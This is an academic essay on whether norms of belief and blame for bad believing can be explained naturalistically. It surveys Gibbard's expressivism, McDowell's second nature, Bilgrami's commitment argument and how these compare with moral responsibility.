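A useful practice may not be a justified one. Buckley (2022), in *Evidence and Epistemic Normativity*, takes up Christine Korsgaard's distinction between explaining a practice and justifying what it demands of people. If politicians had invented morality to control people, that would explain why people have it. But it would not give someone a reason to do the right thing when they found it hard and knew that nobody would find out if they didn't.

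A practice that benefits everyone is easier to defend than one that benefits politicians, but it can still be unfair to particular people. Suppose a railway fined its clerks whenever they gave a passenger the wrong time, even if the departure board had misled them. The clerks might become more careful and passengers might miss fewer trains, but a clerk who reasonably trusted the board would not be at fault. Criticising the adult with the injured child might similarly teach everyone else to wipe the glass.

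Hannon and Woodard can reject these examples because they hold that people are open to criticism only for *culpable* violations, and that people may hold one another to the norms because the practice is "legitimate". But a naturalist still has to explain what makes a violation culpable and a practice legitimate.

Alston's isolated community raises a related problem. Suppose it enforces a rule against questioning its traditions. If enforcing a rule were enough to make breaking it wrong, a villager who asked for evidence would be doing something wrong. Hannon and Woodard could say that the rule does not help people form true beliefs. This reply gives the right verdict on the villager, but it makes the norm depend on usefulness rather than enforcement, and the railway's fines were useful too.

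The social theory therefore gives a good naturalistic explanation of why people demand reasons from one another. It defeats the strong conclusion only if a demand is proper whenever making such demands is useful, and the case of the clerk suggests that this is false. It does not defeat the weak conclusion, because it adds facts about communities to those that theories of content already use.

### Plans and attitudes

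On Allan Gibbard's account, a naturalist need not look for a fact that makes the demand proper. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he argued that to call something rational is to express acceptance of norms that permit it. He later described such judgments as plans. To say that the adult who made the promise ought to have wiped the glass is, roughly, to plan to wipe it if one is ever in exactly her position. Gibbard explained blame through feelings, holding that an act is wrong if it makes sense for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry. To say that these feelings "make sense" is to express acceptance of norms for guilt and anger.

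In *Meaning and Normativity* (2012), Gibbard applied this approach to meaning. He held that the *concept* of meaning is normative but the *property* it picks out is natural. People had the concept of water long before they had the concept of H2O, but both concepts pick out the same substance. Similarly, to say that a child means addition by "+" is partly to say which sums she ought to accept, but the fact about her that makes this true could be a natural one. Gibbard can therefore agree with Boghossian that "correct" is a normative word without giving up naturalism.

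This approach makes good sense of disagreements about whether the members of the isolated community are to blame. If the verdicts express different standards, we would expect that nobody can establish which is right, as Toribio holds. This would be puzzling if the verdicts were descriptions.

However, Gibbard has to show that people can reason with "ought" as they do with descriptive words. Someone who says "If she ought to have wiped the glass, so ought her husband" is not planning to wipe anything. But Geach pointed out that words keep their meaning in unasserted sentences, so "ought" means the same there as in a plain criticism of her. Gibbard therefore represents each judgment by the combinations of possible facts and complete plans that it allows. The sentence about the husband rules out any combination in which the plan is to wipe the glass in her position but not in his. This shows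 which plans are consistent with each other, but critics can still ask why combining inconsistent plans is a mistake in reasoning and not just a change of attitude.

Another difficulty is that plans have content. A plan to wipe the glass is about the glass, so a naturalist who explains norms by plans still needs a theory of content. If the concept of content is normative too, then saying that someone has this plan also expresses a plan of the speaker's. The property of having the plan may still be natural, so this is not a contradiction. But it means that Gibbard's approach cannot replace a naturalistic theory of content.

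If Gibbard is right, Toribio's weak conclusion stands, but the strong one no longer counts against naturalism. Even a complete description of the two adults would not imply that one of them should have checked, because saying that she should have checked does something other than describe her.

### Second nature

John McDowell thinks that norms are real and natural, even though they cannot be reduced to anything else. In *Mind and World* (1994), he objects to the assumption that nature contains only what scientific laws can describe. He takes from Aristotle the idea that a good upbringing gives people habits of thought and feeling that become *second nature* and enable them to recognise reasons. On this view, the ability to recognise reasons is natural because people acquire it through an ordinary upbringing.

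On this view, a child whose parents keep asking "Was the glass clear?" develops a habit of wiping it. She also comes to see that mist is a reason to look again, and that a promise to the neighbours is a reason to make the effort.

The risk is that an upbringing can make almost any norm seem obvious. Children in the isolated community might find it just as obvious that nobody should question tradition. McDowell replies that people can criticise their standards only from within, a few at a time, like sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. People probably do improve their standards this way, but that does not explain, without using normative terms, how recognising a reason differs from merely having learnt to think there is one. McDowell does not think such an explanation is needed.

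McDowell could also do more to explain why responding to reasons matters. In *Epistemic Normativity Without Epistemic Teleology*, Kiesewetter (2025) argues that the value of true beliefs cannot explain this, and considers two other explanations. Following reasons for belief may be good because it exercises the virtue of responding to reasons, or because it is good to follow reasons of any kind. Either explanation would strengthen McDowell's position, but both take reasons for granted, so neither helps anyone who wants to reduce reasons to something else.

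Whether McDowell refutes the strong conclusion depends on what "naturalistic" means. His theory is not naturalistic by Shea's definition, which requires illuminating connections with non-normative properties, and in that sense he agrees with the strong conclusion. In his own wider sense, his theory is naturalistic and the strong conclusion is false. The dispute is also about substance, because McDowell expects that nobody will reduce reasons to non-normative facts, and a successful reduction would prove him wrong. He accepts the weak conclusion in either sense.

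### Beliefs as commitments

Akeel Bilgrami goes further than Toribio. In *Self-Knowledge and Resentment* (2006), he argues that naturalists cannot explain beliefs at all, because beliefs are themselves normative. In outline, the argument runs:

1. To believe something is to have a commitment. Someone who believes that it is raining is committed to thinking and doing what they ought to if it is, such as not also believing that the garden is dry.
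2. People can have a commitment without living up to it, provided they are prepared to accept criticism when they fail and to try to do better.
3. Nobody can fail to live up to a disposition in this way. A person who hardly ever does something under the right conditions simply isn't disposed to do it.
4. Nobody can *define* a commitment as a disposition or any other natural state, because one can grant that a person is in that state and still ask what they ought to think or do.
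5. Nobody can *discover* that a commitment is a natural state either, as chemists discovered that water is H2O.
6. So beliefs are not natural states.

The fourth step adapts G. E. Moore's argument that no natural property can be the meaning of "good", because it always makes sense to ask whether something with that property is good. Many naturalists reply that Moore's argument applies only to definitions, so Bilgrami needs a fifth step, which uses an idea of Frege's. A rational person could once have doubted that water was H2O, because they thought of water as the clear liquid in rivers. Similarly, a rational person can doubt that a belief is a certain brain state, because they think of the belief in some other way. If that other way of thinking involves only natural properties, Moore's question arises again. If it involves a normative property, the naturalist has to explain that property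 too.

P. F. Strawson's idea is that responsible agents are people others can be justified in resenting. Bilgrami argues that resenting someone is justified only if that person knows the beliefs and desires they are acting on. So accountable people normally know what they believe, and they do not learn this by looking inward. The second step supports the same conclusion, because nobody could be prepared to accept criticism for a commitment they didn't know they had.

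If the argument is sound, it establishes the strong conclusion for more beliefs than Toribio had in mind. Someone who believes there are three steps outside the front door is committed to there not being four, so even this belief, which Toribio calls mindless, would be beyond naturalistic explanation.

The first step is doubtful, however. Bilgrami allows that people have dispositions as well as commitments. A man might be sincerely committed to the belief that his female colleagues are as able as he is, but be disposed to ignore what they say. A naturalist can reply that such dispositions have content too, and that they explain why the child fetches an umbrella after misreading the gauge. Commitment would then be a further status that some people have toward their beliefs. Bilgrami's argument might show that this status is not natural without showing the same about content.

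Gibbard's distinction between concepts and properties can be used to answer the fifth step. Bilgrami assumes that if a rational person can think of one thing in two ways, each way must involve a different property. But the two concepts might differ in what people do with them. People might use one to describe a brain state and the other to plan what to think when in it. There would then be no further property to explain. Unless Bilgrami can rule this out, the argument shows only that the *concept* of belief is normative, which Gibbard already accepts.

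### The comparison with moral responsibility

Each of these positions has a counterpart in moral philosophy. Philippa Foot argued in 1972 that moral requirements might depend on people's aims. J. L. Mackie described morality as a device for solving problems that arise when people live together, and Hannon and Woodard present their theory as its counterpart for belief. Gibbard wrote about moral judgments first, McDowell took second nature from Aristotle's ethics, and Moore's argument was about goodness. So a naturalist who can explain why people ought to keep their promises may also be able to explain why the adult should have wiped the glass. She made a promise, so the neighbours may be blaming her for an ordinary moral failing.

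If all blame for beliefs were like this, accountability for beliefs would not be a separate problem. *Scepticism about epistemic blame* argues that there is probably no special kind of blame for bad believing, partly because judging that someone has believed badly already does everything such blame is supposed to do. Piovarchy (2025) argues in *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism* that this and similar challenges fail. They disagree about cases like that of Joe the logician, who has broken no promise and harmed nobody. A sceptic can answer, as Papineau would have to, that Joe merely reasoned badly.

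The reasons that count for belief differ from those that count for action. A reward can be a good reason to do something, but if Alexei benefits from believing that his wife is faithful, that is no evidence that she is. This makes norms for belief harder to explain in terms of means and ends than norms for action.

McGrath also points out that people can have moral reasons to be moral, since moral people generally do others good, but they can't have evidence for a general policy of following evidence. Evidence is always evidence for some particular belief, so someone who asks "Why should I follow my evidence at all?" can get only a practical answer. McGrath doubts that this is a problem, because evidence can be a reason to believe something even if nobody has justified the general policy.

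The most important difference is where an explanation can start. A naturalist about morality can take beliefs and desires for granted and ask how creatures that have them come to owe one another anything. A naturalist about belief cannot start there if Bilgrami is right, or if Brandom is right that norms give claims their content, because nobody could then have beliefs without already being subject to norms. The dog under the tree is a good reason to doubt this, because it can have a false belief about the squirrel without owing anybody an answer.
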